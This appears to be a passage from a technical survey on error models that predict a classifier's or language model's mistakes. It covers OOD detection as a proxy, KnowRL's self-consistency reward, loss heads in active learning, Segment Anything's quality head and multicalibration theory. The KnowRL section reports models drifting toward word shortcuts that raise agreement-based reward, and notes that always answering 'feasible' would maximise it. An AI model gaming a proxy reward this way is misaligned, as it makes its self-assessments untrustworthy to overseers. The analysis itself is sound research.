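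Guérin and colleagues ran the same kind of comparison on real classifiers. They used three datasets as familiar data and paired each with nine OOD sets, for 27 pairs. Of the nine sets, three contained objects from new categories, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated images, and three contained adversarial images, which have small changes designed to make a classifier fail. They tested each pair with two network designs, for 54 test cases. Since the researchers knew where every image came from, they could simulate a perfect OOD detector and count how many of the classifier's mistakes it caught.

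The perfect detector did best on new categories, where the classifier can't be right because the correct answer is not among its options. Even there, its median recall was below 0.93, so it typically missed more than 7% of the classifier's mistakes, all of them on familiar images. Recall was lower for altered and adversarial images, and many of the outputs it rejected for those images were right.

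The figure of 0.93 depends heavily on how many novel images the test contains. A classifier with 93.7% accuracy makes 630 mistakes on 10,000 familiar images. If the test adds 10,000 novel images, all of which the classifier gets wrong, a perfect OOD detector catches 10,000 of 10,630 mistakes, a recall of 94%. If it adds only 100, the detector catches 100 of 730, or 14%. Novel objects are probably much rarer in ordinary use than in these tests, so OOD detection alone would usually miss a larger share of mistakes in ordinary use.

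The researchers also tested whether comparing monitors on the proxy task, detecting OOD inputs, gives the same results as comparing them on detecting mistakes. They compared every pair of six published monitors statistically across the 54 cases, once on each task, and the results differed. Outside-the-Box, a monitor that rejects an image if its internal representation falls outside the range of the training images, clearly had the highest recall for mistakes but not for OOD inputs. The benefit of ReAct, a technique that limits unusually large internal values, was clearest for detecting mistakes.

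This is good evidence against relying on OOD scores to choose a monitor, but the researchers compared patterns of statistical significance and didn't measure how many more mistakes the monitor with the best OOD score would let through. The 54 cases are also not fully independent, because they reuse three familiar test sets and six trained networks. Where a monitor needed a threshold, the researchers used the one with the best F1 score, which a developer could not find without labelled data.

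The choice of goal can change how developers build a monitor. All the training images count as normal data when the goal is to detect OOD inputs, but it makes little sense to include images that the classifier gets wrong when the goal is to detect mistakes. One of the CIFAR-10 classifiers misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. When Guérin and colleagues left such images out while fitting a simple version of Outside-the-Box, its average recall for mistakes rose from 0.75 to 0.77, with almost no change in precision.

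#### Medical images

The problem is most serious when nearly all inputs are familiar, as in a hospital that uses the same scanner every day. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker, 2022) compared nine confidence scores on six datasets, including chest X-rays, breast ultrasound scans and photographs of the retina. The baseline was the softmax score, the probability that the classifier gives to its own answer. Several of the other methods were known for improving OOD detection or calibration. One, ConfidNet, is an error model that estimates the probability the classifier gave to the correct category.

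None of the methods consistently beat the softmax score, and this held when the researchers repeated most of the comparisons with two other network designs. Mistakes were detectable to some degree on every dataset, with AUROCs above 0.75. But on most datasets, a threshold that wrongly flagged 20% of the correct outputs still missed a large share of the mistakes.

Bernhardt and colleagues trained all their classifiers with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Otherwise, a method that requires dropout might have got credit for changing the classifier. They also preferred AUROC to the risk–coverage curve, because the curve would have favoured methods that make the classifier more accurate.

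They conclude that OOD detection and calibration are not reliable proxies for detecting mistakes on familiar data. Their evidence is less direct than Guérin and colleagues', because the methods' success at OOD detection comes from earlier papers that used other data. On medical images, a method might have lost its advantage at OOD detection too. The breast ultrasound test set is also small, with about 156 images and 40 mistakes, so the AUROC has a standard error of about 0.04 and modest improvements would be hard to detect. The other test sets are much larger, but no method wins consistently on those either.

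#### Inputs with no right answer

OOD detection is still useful for purposes other than predicting errors. If a program that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays receives a picture of a knee, the answer "no pneumonia" may be true, but no doctor should use it. A test that only checks whether the answer matches the patient's condition would count it as correct. An OOD detector could reject the picture without assessing the answer. It could also flag inputs unlike any used to test an error model.

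This is a reason to test OOD detection separately and to include unfamiliar inputs in tests of error models. Guérin and colleagues recommend including them and point out that papers on detecting mistakes rarely do. Jaeger and colleagues built FD-Shifts partly to bring such tests together. None of this justifies accepting an OOD score as evidence about predicted error, because even a correct warning that an input is unfamiliar does not give the size of the error. In later work by Tolloso and colleagues, for example, models badly underestimated their errors on unfamiliar arrangements of atoms.

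### Self-consistency and unanswerable questions

For language models, a common proxy is self-consistency, or how often a model gives the same answer when asked the same question several times. Another is the ability to recognize unanswerable questions. *KnowRL* (Kale and Dhami, 2025) uses self-consistency as a training reward and both proxies as tests.

In KnowRL, a language model invents tasks that it considers feasible or infeasible for itself. It then judges each task eight times, and the reward is the share of judgements that agree with the majority. If six of the eight are "feasible", the reward is 0.75. The reward calculation doesn't involve attempting the task, so the reward doesn't depend on whether the majority is right. A model that called every task feasible would always get the maximum reward.

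Checking whether a model's answers agree can reveal some errors. If a model gives a different date each time someone asks when a battle took place, most of its answers must be wrong. But a model that has learned the wrong date may repeat it every time. Rewarding agreement reduces the variation between judgements but leaves these consistent mistakes in place.

The published settings raise another doubt because they use a temperature of zero for the repeated judgements, so the model always chooses its most likely next word. Eight runs of the same prompt should then be almost identical, and nearly every task would get the full reward. Either the judgements varied for a reason the paper doesn't explain, or the reward did little to distinguish good judgements from bad ones.

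Kale and Dhami trained two small language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, for 30 rounds. In their first test, a model generates feasible and infeasible tasks and is later checked on whether it judges them the same way. Agreement rose from 33.6% to 43.0% for Llama and from 39.2% to 48.3% for Qwen. The paper reports agreement as accuracy and gives Llama's gain as 28%, which is the relative increase. Training rewarded agreement, so a rise is expected. If the later judgement is a choice between "feasible" and "infeasible", a model that always gave the same answer would score 50%, more than either model scored after training.

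The second test uses outside labels, with 500 answerable and 500 unanswerable questions from the SelfAware dataset. After training, the F1 score rose from 56.1 to 63.1 for Llama and from 62.2 to 68.3 for Qwen. The paper compares these scores only with the same models' scores before training. If F1 measures how well a model finds the unanswerable questions, a model that called every question unanswerable would score 66.7, with 50% precision and 100% recall. That is higher than Llama's final score and only slightly lower than Qwen's.

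A model could get a perfect score on this test without being able to predict its own mistakes. Suppose it recognises all 500 unanswerable questions and says it can answer all the others, but gets 200 of those wrong. Its F1 score is 100, though it predicted none of these errors. A perfect detector of new image categories would likewise miss mistakes on images from familiar categories.

"Infeasible" can also describe a task that a model might refuse for ethical reasons, even if it could do it well. One example that Qwen generated asked for the best way to extract social security numbers and home addresses from customers' emails.

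Kale and Dhami say they treat self-knowledge as separate from uncertainty estimation, so it would be unfair to fault KnowRL for not producing calibrated probabilities. But they also present KnowRL as a way for models to recognise what they know. They could easily have tested that directly by asking each model whether it could answer each of the 500 answerable questions, then grading its answers. They had already done something similar when graduate students checked the model's solutions to 50 feasible tasks used as examples in the prompts.

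KnowRL also shows that training on a proxy can weaken any connection the proxy had to the real goal. During training, the models drifted towards tasks that were too simple or too complicated, because certain words made agreement more likely. The researchers added filters to remove near-duplicates, oddly written tasks and tasks with words such as "image" or "video", which a text-only model can easily recognise as infeasible. These filters block the shortcuts that people noticed, but finding others would require measuring whether the judgements are right.

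### Choosing training data

In active learning, a developer repeatedly chooses which new examples to pay people to label. If the developer only wants a better base model, downstream gain is the right measure, and there is no need to check whether the predicted errors are accurate. But the gain doesn't show that the same predictions would work in a monitor.

In *Learning Loss for Active Learning*, Yoo and Kweon tested the loss head mainly by using it to choose training examples. They first trained the base model and its head together on 1,000 randomly chosen labelled examples. The head then predicted the loss on unlabelled examples, and they labelled the 1,000 with the highest predictions and added them to the training set. After repeating this cycle, they compared the final base models with those from random, entropy and core-set selection. Entropy selection picks the examples on which the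 base model's probabilities are most spread out, and core-set selection picks examples that differ from one another.

| Task (measure) | Random | Core-set | Entropy | Loss head | Pairs the head ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images (accuracy, %) | 87.6 | 90.1 | 90.6 | 91.0 | 91% |
| Finding objects (mean average precision, %) | 71.2 | 71.7 | 72.2 | 73.4 | about 70% |
| Locating body parts (correct points, %) | 78.6 | 79.9 | 79.0 | 80.5 | about 75% |

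The last column measures ranking directly. Yoo and Kweon took pairs of test examples and checked whether the one with the higher predicted loss also had the higher true loss, so guessing would score 50%. For body parts, they also report that predicted loss had a correlation of 0.68 with true loss, compared with 0.45 for entropy. That comparison slightly favors the loss-prediction head, because the base model for this task doesn't output probabilities and they had to convert its output to compute entropy.

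These results show that the head could rank losses, but they don't support any claim about their size. Yoo and Kweon first tried to minimise the squared difference between predicted and true loss. This worked badly, because the true losses shrank as the base model improved and the head mostly followed the changing scale. They then trained the head on pairs instead. If example i has a higher true loss than example j, and gᵢ and gⱼ are the predictions, the penalty is

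max(0, 1 − (gᵢ − gⱼ))

The penalty disappears once the prediction for i is at least 1 higher. Adding 100 to every prediction does not change the penalty, so this head's output is not in the units of the loss, unlike that of most loss heads. A follow-up, *Learning to Rank for Active Learning* (2020), went further and treated the whole problem as ordering a list.

On image classification, the version with squared differences ranked losses less accurately and led to a less accurate base model, which is also some evidence that ranking ability contributed to the gain. But ranking accuracy and the gain were only loosely related across tasks. The head ranked best on image classification, where its lead over entropy was smallest, at 0.4 points. It ranked much worse on the other two tasks, where it led by 1.2 and 1.5 points, although points on different measures aren't strictly comparable.

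#### Rival causes of the gain

A rival explanation is that learning to predict loss might improve the base model's internal representations, as other extra tasks sometimes do, whichever examples the developer selects. The head's training also adjusted the base model for the first 120 of 200 passes through the image classification data. The paper reports that the loss-head method was the most accurate in every cycle, including the first, when all the methods had the same 1,000 random images. Any lead in that cycle could not have come from better selection.

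A second possibility is that the selected examples are more varied. The 1,000 images with the highest predicted loss may be near-copies of one another, which would waste labels. To reduce this problem, Yoo and Kweon drew a random 10,000 images from the pool in each cycle and selected only from those. They acknowledge that the head does not account for diversity. Two methods that predict error equally well could therefore produce different gains because one selects a wider range of images.

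A downstream gain can make the less accurate of two error models look better, because the examples with the highest expected error may be too noisy to learn from. Suppose a pool contains 100 mumbled recordings with an expected error of 0.5 words each and 100 recordings in an unfamiliar accent with an expected error of 0.4 words each, and a developer can pay to label 100 of them. A perfect error model ranks the mumbled recordings first, but labelling them does not improve the speech recogniser. A worse error model that underestimates the error on mumbled recordings enough to rank them second would select the accented ones, and the recogniser would improve.

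### Curiosity in a simulated room

A robot that learns by exploring has to choose its own training data. *Learning to Play With Intrinsically-Motivated, Self-Aware Agents* (Haber, Mrowca and colleagues, 2018) describes a simulated agent that moves around a room and can push objects within two metres. Its base model, called the world model, takes images from before and after an action and predicts what the action was. The error model, called the self-model, is a second network that takes the latest images and a possible action and predicts the world model's loss over the next few steps.

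At each step, the agent considers 1,000 random actions. It chooses action a with probability proportional to exp(β × predicted loss), where β is a fixed positive number, so it is more likely to choose actions with higher predicted loss. At first it mostly learned how its own movements changed the view. Once it could predict those changes easily, it began to approach and push objects.

The researchers compared this agent with one that acted at random, and with one whose world model had a frozen image encoder, the part that turns images into internal numbers, with random values that never changed:

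| Measure (one object in the room) | Random actions | Guided by self-model | Guided, frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frames with an object within reach | 0.4% | 61.1% | 47.9% |
| Accuracy at inferring the force applied | 42.1% | 51.1% | 33.1% |
| Accuracy at recognising 16 objects | 12.3% | 28.5% | 22.0% |

The gains over random actions are large, but Haber and colleagues report no score for the self-model's predictions on held-out data. They show maps of predicted loss in which actions that lead towards an object have higher values. A good error model would predict this, but the maps don't compare predicted loss with measured loss.

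A much simpler object detector might have guided the agent as well as the self-model did. In the experiments with one object, the self-model predicted only whether the loss would be above a threshold, which the researchers describe as "tuned for object attention". They explain that the threshold needed to be below almost all the losses during play with objects and above almost all the losses during movement alone. Predicting high loss was therefore nearly the same as predicting that an object would be within reach, which a detector could do without any information about the world model's errors.

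More varied data could also explain much of the gain. With two objects in the room during training, even the random agent's accuracy at recognising objects rose from 12.3% to 16.1%. The guided agent reached 39.7%. The researchers also searched the layers of both networks for the best features for recognition, so some of the improvement may have come from the self-model's features rather than a better world model.

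Haber and colleagues discuss attraction to noise at length. If the agent presses an object straight into the floor, the object stays still however hard it presses, so the world model can't infer the force from the images and its loss stays high forever. An agent guided by an accurate self-model would therefore keep pressing the object. They also tried a world model that predicts the next image's internal representation, but say it was unclear whether this fully solved the problem. They suggest rewarding learning progress, which is how much the loss falls with practice.

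### Segment Anything's quality head

In *Segment Anything*, Mintun, Ravi and colleagues (2023) used predicted error to build a dataset of 1.1 billion object outlines, or masks. An extra head on the model estimates how well each mask overlaps the true one, measured as intersection over union (IoU). Because a point on a shirt could mean the shirt or the person wearing it, the model proposes up to three masks per point and ranks them by estimated IoU. When building the dataset, the researchers also discarded masks with an estimated IoU below 88 on a scale of 0 to 100.

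To check the result, professional annotators corrected about 50,000 masks from 500 images. For 94% of the masks, the original and corrected versions overlapped by more than 90%. For comparison, earlier studies found that masks drawn by different people overlap by 85% to 91%.

This is good evidence about the dataset but weak evidence about the head, because the annotators saw only masks that had passed the filter. If 94% of the discarded masks were equally good, the head would have contributed nothing, yet the check would have given the same result. The masks had also passed other filters, including one that removed masks whose shape changed when the model's cut-off for including a pixel moved slightly. And since the annotators started from the model's own masks and used the model to edit them, they may have left some errors uncorrected. Mintun and colleagues also chose the filters' thresholds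 by looking at the number and quality of the masks that passed, so a threshold of 88 doesn't mean a mask with an estimate of 88 has an overlap of 88%.

Later users have chosen thresholds in the same practical way. *Zero-Shot Object-Centric Representation Learning* (2024) tried keeping masks with a predicted IoU above 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99, and found that 0.9 gave the best results on all its datasets. This is a sensible way to set a filter, but it doesn't show that the predictions are accurate, because 0.9 could be the best threshold even if masks with a predicted IoU of 0.9 had a true IoU of 0.7.

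One experiment comes closer to testing the head. Mintun and colleagues gave the model a single point per object on 23 datasets and compared it with RITM, an older program for tracing objects. Segment Anything did better than RITM on 16 datasets when the head chose among the three masks, and on all 23 when the researchers chose the mask closest to the reference. The head therefore often doesn't choose the closest mask. Some of these mismatches are unavoidable. If the reference outlines the shirt and the head scores the whole person highest, both masks may be valid, and nothing in the image shows which one the annotator meant.

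Choosing the best of three masks also doesn't guarantee a good one. *Segment Anything Model for Medical Image Analysis* (2023) tests the model on medical scans and always uses the mask with the highest confidence. The measured IoU ranged from 0.91 on the best dataset to 0.11 on the worst. Comparing those values with the head's own estimates would show whether the head gave the bad masks low scores. This test can be run on any dataset with reference outlines.

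### Controls for downstream gains

A researcher can find out how much of a gain comes from accurate predictions by replacing them with other numbers and leaving the rest of the system unchanged. Using a constant removes all information about individual inputs. Shuffling the predictions keeps the same values but attaches them to the wrong inputs. Using the true errors, where the researcher can compute them, shows what a perfect error model would achieve in the same system.

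Suppose a developer tries this with the dictation recogniser and gets these results after ten rounds of active learning:

| Loss head attached? | Values used to choose recordings | Words transcribed correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No | None (random choice) | 88.0% |
| Yes | Constant (random choice) | 89.0% |
| Yes | Predictions shuffled within each speaker | 90.0% |
| Yes | Actual predictions | 91.5% |
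| Yes | True errors | 90.5% |

The full gain, from the first row to the fourth, is 3.5 points. Attaching the head adds 1 point even when recordings are chosen at random, so that point comes from auxiliary training. Choosing the right speakers adds another point, and choosing the right recordings from each speaker adds 1.5. A developer who compared only the first and fourth rows would credit all 3.5 points to the error predictions. Choosing recordings by their true errors produces a worse recogniser than choosing them by predicted errors, which suggests that the true errors lead the developer to pick more mumbled or wrongly labelled recordings.

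Shuffling the predictions across the whole pool would add nothing here, because choosing the highest of the shuffled values is the same as choosing at random. Shuffling is more useful when the predictions determine how much computation a system uses. Suppose a phone runs a slower, better recogniser on the 20% of messages with the highest predicted error. A constant prediction would send all or none of the messages to the slower recogniser, but shuffled predictions would still send 20%. If the results are just as good after shuffling, the gain came from the extra computation and not from choosing the right messages.

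Haber and colleagues compared their agent with one that acted at random, which is effectively the constant control. If the self-model predicted the same loss for every action, the agent would choose among the 1,000 actions at random. The comparison therefore shows that the predictions carried some useful information. To test whether the predictions reflected more than whether an object was present, the researchers could have compared the agent with one that stays close to objects for the same share of the time. They could also have saved the state of the simulation, tried a sample of actions from it, and measured the true losses.

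Yoo and Kweon could have added a control in which the base model has a loss head but the images are chosen at random. They could also have selected images by true loss, because CIFAR-10 has labels for every image the experiment treats as unlabelled. For Segment Anything, the researchers' own choice of the best mask is a control that uses true errors. Picking one of the three masks at random would show how much the head adds.

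Small gains need repeated runs as well as controls. Yoo and Kweon averaged five runs for image classification and three for object detection, each with a different initial set of labelled images. With so few runs, a lead of 0.4 points could be due to chance unless the results vary little from run to run. A researcher can add increasing amounts of random noise to the predictions and repeat the experiment at each level. If the gain depends on accurate predictions, it should shrink as the noise increases.

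## What theory says an error model can add

A classifier that outputs probabilities already implies an estimate of its own error. An error model is worth training only if it improves on that estimate. Gollakota and colleagues proved that it can do so only where the base model's probabilities are wrong in a pattern that the error model can detect. The same pattern could be used to correct the base model. Their proof is for base models that predict a yes-or-no outcome, although they say many of the results extend to more categories.

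### The self-entropy predictor

Suppose a bank's base model gives a probability p that a borrower will repay. The outcome y is 1 if the borrower repays and 0 otherwise. The theory requires a proper loss (a proper scoring rule), such as squared loss, (y − p)².

If borrowers really repaid with probability p, the loss would be (1 − p)² with probability p and p² with probability 1 − p. The average, p(1 − p), is the self-entropy predictor for squared loss. For logarithmic loss, the same reasoning gives −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p). At p = 0.8 the two estimates are 0.16 and 0.50, and neither needs any training.

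Let L be the realised loss, s the self-entropy estimate and g the error model's prediction. Gollakota and colleagues define the error model's advantage as

advantage = average of (L − s)² − average of (L − g)²

The noise from chance outcomes cancels, so a positive advantage means that g is closer than s to the expected loss.

Suppose the base model gives every borrower a 0.8 probability of repaying. Half the borrowers are existing customers, 95% of whom repay, and half are new customers, 65% of whom repay.

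| | Existing customers | New customers |
|---|---|---|
| True repayment rate | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Base model's probability | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Self-entropy estimate of the loss | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Expected loss | 0.07 | 0.25 |

Overall, 80% of borrowers repay, so the base model is calibrated. The self-entropy predictor correctly estimates the average loss at 0.16, but this estimate is 0.09 too high for existing customers and 0.09 too low for new ones. An error model that receives the customer's group can predict 0.07 and 0.25 instead, which gives it an advantage of 0.09², or 0.0081.

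This gain is modest, since the error model removes about 14% of the self-entropy predictor's mean squared error of 0.0576. The rest comes from chance in who repays, which no error model that receives only the group could remove. With 1,000 borrowers, the standard error of the measured advantage would be about 0.0013, so a tester could easily detect the advantage.

### The link to multicalibration

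A base model is multicalibrated if its probabilities are right on average within many subgroups as well as overall. To measure violations, a tester chooses a weight c between −1 and 1 for each input and computes the average of c × (y − p). Multicalibration error is the largest absolute value of this average over a chosen class of weight functions. In the bank example, a weight of 1 for everyone gives an average of zero, because the model is calibrated overall. A weight of 1 for existing customers and −1 for new ones gives 0.15.

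The main theorem takes a class of error models, such as all decision trees up to a certain size, and builds a class of weight functions from them. For losses between 0 and 1, it states that

½ × largest advantage ≤ multicalibration error ≤ √(largest advantage in a slightly wider class)

The wider class contains the original error models and blends of each one with the self-entropy predictor. No error model in the original class has a positive advantage if the multicalibration error is zero, but some error model in the wider class has a substantial advantage if the multicalibration error is large.

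The theorem applies to each set of inputs an error model might receive. An error model that receives only p can gain an advantage only if the base model is miscalibrated in the ordinary sense. One that also receives the input can exploit miscalibration in subgroups defined by the input. One that receives a representation can also exploit miscalibration in subgroups defined by the representation.

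#### Why an advantage reveals a violation

The proof of the left-hand inequality is short. Any proper loss can be written as

L = H(p) + (y − p) × H′(p)

where H(p) is the self-entropy estimate and H′(p) is its slope, which equals the loss when y = 1 minus the loss when y = 0. For squared loss, H′(p) = 1 − 2p. The self-entropy predictor therefore misses the realised loss by L − s = (y − p) × H′(p).

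Let δ = g − s be the difference between the two predictions. Then L − g = (L − s) − δ, and expanding the square gives

advantage = 2 × average of δ(L − s) − average of δ²

The last term can't be negative before it is subtracted, so an advantage of α requires the average of δ(L − s) to be at least α/2. Replacing L − s with the expression above gives

average of δ × H′(p) × (y − p) ≥ α/2

This is a multicalibration test with weight c = δ × H′(p), and the base model fails it by at least α/2.

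For the bank, δ is −0.09 for existing customers and 0.09 for new ones, and H′(0.8) is −0.6. The weights are therefore 0.054 and −0.054, and the average is 0.0081. This is twice the guaranteed minimum of 0.00405, because the error model's predictions are exactly right.

The weights also show how to correct the base model. A positive weight means that p should rise, and a negative one that it should fall. Since this error model is exact, dividing δ by the slope gives the whole correction:

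- existing customers: 0.8 + (−0.09)/(−0.6) = 0.95
- new customers: 0.8 + 0.09/(−0.6) = 0.65

The correction lowers the base model's average loss from 0.16 to 0.1375. The corrected model's self-entropy estimates, 0.0475 and 0.2275, are exactly right, so the error model can add nothing more. A real error model makes mistakes, and dividing by a small slope would magnify them, so smaller steps are safer.

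#### From a violation to an error model

For the right-hand inequality, suppose a tester finds a function δ, with values between −1 and 1, for which the average of δ × H′(p) × (y − p) is β. Gollakota and colleagues show that predicting s + βδ then has an advantage of at least β². In the bank example, the tester could set δ to −1 for existing customers and 1 for new ones. Then β is 0.09, the predictions are 0.07 and 0.25, and the advantage is 0.0081 again.

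Developers can use this link to audit a base model without listing subgroups in advance. They train an ordinary regression to predict its loss and check on held-out data whether the regression beats the self-entropy predictor. If it does, they have found a fault and a way to reduce it. Otherwise, the model may still have a fault, because the regression may be too simple or may have had too little data.

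Different users may also care about different losses. A lender with little capital might count a default as far more costly than a missed customer, while a larger lender might not. Gollakota and colleagues describe an algorithm that trains one base model whose self-entropy estimates predict its loss nearly as well as the best error model in a chosen class does, for every proper loss that doesn't change too sharply with p. Users would then not need a separate error model for each loss. The algorithm assumes a learning procedure that reliably finds patterns of the relevant kind when they exist.

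### The blind spot

At p = 0.5, squared loss is always 0.25, so the self-entropy estimate is perfect and no error model can have an advantage, however badly calibrated the base model is. The multicalibration test gives no weight to these cases because the slope 1 − 2p is zero, and it gives little weight to cases nearby. Suppose the bank's model predicted 0.55 for everyone and the true rates were 0.70 and 0.40. The gaps in probability would be the same as before, but the largest possible advantage would be 0.000225, which is 36 times smaller.

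Every strictly proper loss has a single blind spot, so Gollakota and colleagues suggest testing with several losses whose blind spots differ. Squared and logarithmic loss don't work as a pair because both have their blind spot at 0.5. A simple alternative is to add 0.4 to the squared loss whenever the event happens. The base model can't affect this added amount, so the true probability is still the best prediction, but the blind spot moves to 0.7. At p = 0.5 the loss is now 0.65 if the event happens and 0.25 if it doesn't, so an error model can find miscalibration that it would miss with squared loss.

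### The dilemma for loss heads

The theorem applies to classifiers with a loss-prediction head, such as Yoo and Kweon's design. If the head has no real advantage over the self-entropy predictor after training, the developer could have computed an estimate about as good from p alone. A large advantage means that a similarly small network with the same inputs could improve the base model's probabilities.

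Gollakota and colleagues regard little advantage as the better result. A head that has learned to output p(1 − p) has little advantage but may still be very accurate. It might also help during training by revealing faults that the base model then corrects. The researchers compare this with generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to detect another's artificial images. The detector helps during training, but by the end it ideally can't distinguish artificial images from real ones.

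The dilemma is weaker in several common situations. For example, an error model may have information that the base model lacks, as when the hospital knows a patient's history as well as the X-ray. A large advantage then doesn't mean anyone trained the base model badly, because its developers never had that information. The hospital could still use the history to correct the base model's probabilities.

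An error model may also help if it has more computing power than the classifier it checks. A large network on a server can find patterns that a small classifier on a phone may be unable to represent, even with more training. The large network could therefore predict errors that the classifier can't learn to avoid. A developer who can run the large network on every input could use it for the predictions as well, so this exception mainly helps developers who run it only for audits or on a sample.

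Some base models don't estimate their own error. Segment Anything outlines objects, but its output doesn't by itself imply an expected overlap with the true outline. A regression model that predicts a single price also gives no expected error. The self-entropy baseline doesn't exist for these models, so the theorem can't show that their error models are redundant.

If an error model shows that a yes-or-no answer has a 70% chance of being wrong, reversing the answer improves it. But someone who knows that a language model's paragraph about a battle is probably wrong still doesn't know the right account. The model's probabilities for word-pieces don't help much either, because they measure how likely the wording is, and a true statement can be worded in many ways. The theorem does apply to the model's stated confidence, which is a probability for a yes-or-no outcome, whether the answer is right.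 If a probe predicts the loss of that confidence better than its self-entropy does, a developer can use the probe to correct the confidence, though not the answer.

### Experiments on tabular data

Gollakota and colleagues tested the link on two public datasets, one about credit-card defaults and one about a bank's marketing calls. They trained six kinds of base model, from logistic regression to a neural network with three hidden layers. For each one, they trained four kinds of error model to predict its squared loss from the input and p. They defined 13 subgroups in one dataset and 15 in the other, using features such as occupation and education, and measured multicalibration error as the largest calibration error in any subgroup.

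All four kinds of error model had a larger advantage when the base model's multicalibration error was higher. Within each of the poorly calibrated base models (naive Bayes, support vector machines and decision trees), the advantage was also larger in subgroups with worse calibration. For the well-calibrated ones (logistic regression, random forests and neural networks), the advantage was negligible even within subgroups.

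These results agree with the theorem, but they are a narrow test of its practical importance. Six base models on each of two datasets give few independent points for a correlation. Several of the base models were also miscalibrated overall, so an error model that received only p might have gained much of the advantage. Every error model in the experiment also received the input, so the results don't show how much of the advantage came from subgroups.

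The measure of multicalibration also differs from the one in the theorem. It covers only the subgroups the researchers listed, and it doesn't give less weight to predictions near 0.5. The largest error among 13 or 15 groups will partly reflect chance if some groups are small. None of the experiments involved images, text or a loss head, so only the proof supports the dilemma for loss heads.

### Why ordinary labels don't reveal reducible error

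A correct estimate of total error can still mislead someone who wants to improve the base model. In the bank example, the expected loss is 0.07 for existing customers and 0.25 for new ones. The formula that Lahlou and colleagues use splits each loss into a reducible part and an irreducible part. The reducible part is 0.0225 in both groups, while the irreducible part is 0.0475 for existing customers and 0.2275 for new ones. New customers have a higher expected loss only because it is harder to predict which of them will repay.

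This division assumes that everyone in a group has the same chance of repaying, but a better model might be able to identify with certainty which 65% of new customers will repay. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) uses X-rays to illustrate the problem. A base model predicts a 50% chance that the bone needs a cast for each scan in a set. Every scan might be ambiguous, or half might clearly show that a cast is needed and half that it isn't. With one label per scan, half of the labels are "cast" in both cases. The expected squared loss is also 0.25 in both, but the reducible part is zero in the first case and 0.25 in the second.

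Some developers have tried to train a model to report its own lack of knowledge directly. Such a model, called a second-order predictor, outputs a distribution over possible probabilities, which is wider when the model is less sure of the probability. Developers train it by comparing the distribution with ordinary labels. *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) showed that the losses proposed for this purpose don't reward the model for outputting a distribution that reflects its actual uncertainty.

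Their simplest case is a coin with an unknown chance of heads. Suppose the predictor's loss is the average squared loss over its distribution. For an outcome y, this equals

(mean of the distribution − y)² + variance of the distribution

Any spread adds to the loss, whatever the outcome, so the best report is a single probability equal to the share of heads so far. After one toss that lands heads, a predictor trained this way would report complete certainty that the coin always lands heads.

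Developers usually add a penalty for reporting a distribution far from uniform, and they choose its strength, λ. Bengs and colleagues prove that the reported distribution still has no spread if λ is too small, and that it never settles on the true probability if λ is too large. In their simulations with a fair coin, the reported uncertainty depended heavily on λ. On a scale from 0 for a single probability to 9.967 for a uniform distribution, the spread after ten tosses was 0 with λ = 0.00001, 7.4 with λ = 0.1 and almost 10 with λ = 10.

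The simulations give weaker support to the paper's conclusion that reported uncertainty doesn't fall as data accumulates. With λ = 10, the spread fell from 9.958 after ten tosses to 4.870 after 100,000. The spread was 6.530 both after 100 tosses with λ = 0.1 and after 10,000 tosses with λ = 10. This would happen if the simulation applied the penalty once to the whole dataset, but the paper's formula applies it to every toss.

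The 2022 proofs left open whether a better loss might exist. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, extended the negative result to losses in general, for both categories and quantities. Their definition of the expected score shows why. For example, a forecaster might face one coin known to be fair and another drawn from a bag in which half the coins have two heads and half have two tails. The forecaster should report no spread in the probability of heads for the first coin and the widest possible spread for the second. But a single toss of either coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, so any given report has the same expected loss for both. A loss that uses only that toss therefore can't make a different report uniquely best for each coin.

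Error models can still learn total error, because realised loss provides a target for it. Lahlou and colleagues do this and then subtract an estimate of irreducible error, but ordinary labels can't confirm that estimate without further assumptions. A developer could assume, for example, that similar inputs have similar probabilities, but the X-ray example shows that this can fail when the base model treats different scans as similar.

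### What repeated labels make possible

Bengs and colleagues argue that a learner's uncertainty has no ground truth, because it depends on the learner's assumptions and prior knowledge. Other researchers instead target the gap between the base model's probability and the true one. That gap has a true value, determined by the model and the world, and two independent labels for the same input are enough to estimate it.

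The calculation is the same as for an error model tested on two outcomes per input. If y₁ and y₂ are the two labels, p is the model's prediction and p* is the true probability, then (y₁ − p)(y₂ − p) averages (p* − p)², which is the reducible part of the squared loss. Suppose the model predicts 0.5 for every X-ray. The product is then 0.25 when two doctors agree and −0.25 when they disagree. If the X-rays are all ambiguous, the doctors agree half the time and the average is zero. If the X-rays are all clear, the doctors always agree and the average is 0.25. A tester can use these products as the realised values for an error model that claims to predict reducible error, and score its predictions by squared difference as usual.

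The products are noisy. For the bank's new customers, the reducible part is 0.0225, but a single product has a standard deviation of about 0.25, so reducing the standard error to 0.005 would take about 2,500 pairs. Existing customers' outcomes vary less, so about 180 pairs would be enough for them.

Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, build pairs into training. Their model predicts one answer to a question and then predicts a second, independent answer after receiving the first. If the model's probabilities are already right, the first answer gives it no useful information about the second. For an answer y, they estimate the squared gap between predicted and true probability as

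P(y) × [P(y again, given y) − P(y)]

This is 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0 for ambiguous X-rays and 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25 for a mixture of clear ones. The estimate is reliable only if the model's predictions for pairs are calibrated, which a tester can check on held-out pairs.

Johnson and colleagues also tested older methods on an artificial problem with known probabilities. An ensemble and a Gaussian process classifier, which estimates uncertainty from assumptions about how smoothly probabilities vary, both gave low uncertainty estimates in a region where they fitted badly. Evidential deep learning, one of the second-order methods that Bengs and colleagues criticise, gave high ones in a region where it fitted well. The pair method's estimates matched the true gap.

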